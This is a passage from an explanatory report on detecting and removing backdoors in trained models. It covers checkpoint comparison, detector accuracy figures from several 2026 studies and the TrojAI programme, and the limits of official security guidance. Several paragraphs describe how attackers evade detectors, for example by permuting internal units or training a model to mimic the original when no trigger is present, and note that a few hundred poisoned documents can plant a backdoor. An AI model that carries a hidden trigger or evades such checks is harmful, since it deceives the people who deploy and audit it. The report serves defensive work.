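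Comparing checkpoints can help with model C. The team can start with the hashes, which show whether someone changed a file after the job saved it. To look for tampering during training, it could repeat a short stretch between two checkpoints on patched software, with the same batches in the same order, and compare the resulting weights with those in the later checkpoint. Rounding will cause small differences, so the team would need to repeat the stretch more than once to learn how large they normally are. This takes much less computing than a full run, but it would miss an attack during a different stretch.

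The team may prefer to retrain C anyway if it controls something dangerous, but a few tests are probably enough if it only sorts holiday photographs.

### How well backdoor detection works

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector can score very well on its own test set. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the answer the attacker wants without knowing the trigger, averaged 0.98 on 153 language models, while earlier methods averaged about 0.61.

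These scores may not carry over to other kinds of backdoors. BEAT, a detector for backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, averaged 99.6% in its original tests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it failed on backdoors in text classifiers, because its underlying assumption no longer held.

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how outside testers ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. In one contest with language models, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors had an AUC of 1.0, a perfect score. When the testers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the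 worst was close to guessing.

An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a less reliable backdoor. But some detectors still worked against weaker backdoors. In an earlier contest with models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

The programme also had trouble with false alarms, because a clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that resembles a planted trigger. Methods that search the weights for anomalies worked less well as models grew, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge.

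Some newer methods are designed for language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat text it has memorised, which often includes the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner then tests phrases from this text to find any that capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, or that make its answer unusually predictable. It can also find a trigger from a fragment, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

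Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

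One detection method trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the two models should differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor. In tests on eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on one measure. But a real investigator doesn't know the trigger and would have to notice related prompts, which scored much lower. The researchers had also added some prompts on related topics to the test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

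A team that fine-tuned a public model can compare the result with the original. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested ways of turning the differences into a ranked list of words, which might reveal a backdoor's subject. The best method compared the weights and ranked a word from the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

An attacker can evade this method by rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. Methods that compare the two models' activity or outputs still work, but an attacker can defeat those by training the model to behave like the original whenever the trigger is absent. No single method withstood both tricks. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless models on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless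 models, so finding an odd word doesn't prove that a backdoor exists.

How much a clean result is worth depends on how many backdoors the test misses. Suppose the evidence gives model C a 10% chance of being poisoned, and a test wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the test catches 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

If it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 7.6%. The team can't know which figure applies to an unknown attacker's backdoor. Running several tests helps most when they check for different signs, since one trick might otherwise defeat them all.

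Removing a backdoor is no more certain than finding one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ordinary safety training as an unreliable way to remove backdoors, although a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, did better in the models researchers tested. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is clean. Retraining on clean data with clean software is therefore safer when a team has good evidence of poisoning and can afford it.

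### What official guidance covers

The NSA guidance is the most practical for protecting datasets. It covers signatures, permissions, secure storage and the expired domains behind split-view poisoning. It is much less helpful on training software. It recommends securing training pipelines against tampering, but none of its ten general practices is about keeping the framework up to date, so a team could closely follow its advice on datasets and still train with a vulnerable version of PyTorch.

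Two of its suggestions also protect poorly against backdoors. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, no matter how much clean text surrounded them. It also advises treating a sudden change in a model's performance as a likely sign of an attack, and a gradual change as a sign that the incoming data has changed, but a good backdoor causes neither kind of change.

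NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of the main kinds of attack on AI systems, including supply chain attacks on generative models. The OECD notes that it pairs each kind with defences and their limitations. The 2023 edition had a section on unsafe deserialization, the problem with pickle. But the taxonomy is meant to give other standards and guides a common vocabulary, so a training team can't use it as a list of instructions.

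ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, can help defenders anticipate what an intruder might do. Its entry *AI Supply Chain Compromise* explicitly includes the AI software stack. According to ATLAS, intruders may also leave poisoned data or altered models behind to keep their access, which is a reason to check models after any break-in. The defences it lists for supply chain attacks include a bill of materials and verification of AI files, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, has not yet linked AI supply chain compromise to specific files or systems to protect.

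In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains that refers to both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. It describes some defences but leaves each organisation to decide which to put first. A training team can borrow deadlines from general rules such as CISA's directive on patching, but it has to add its own procedure for models it trained before the patch.
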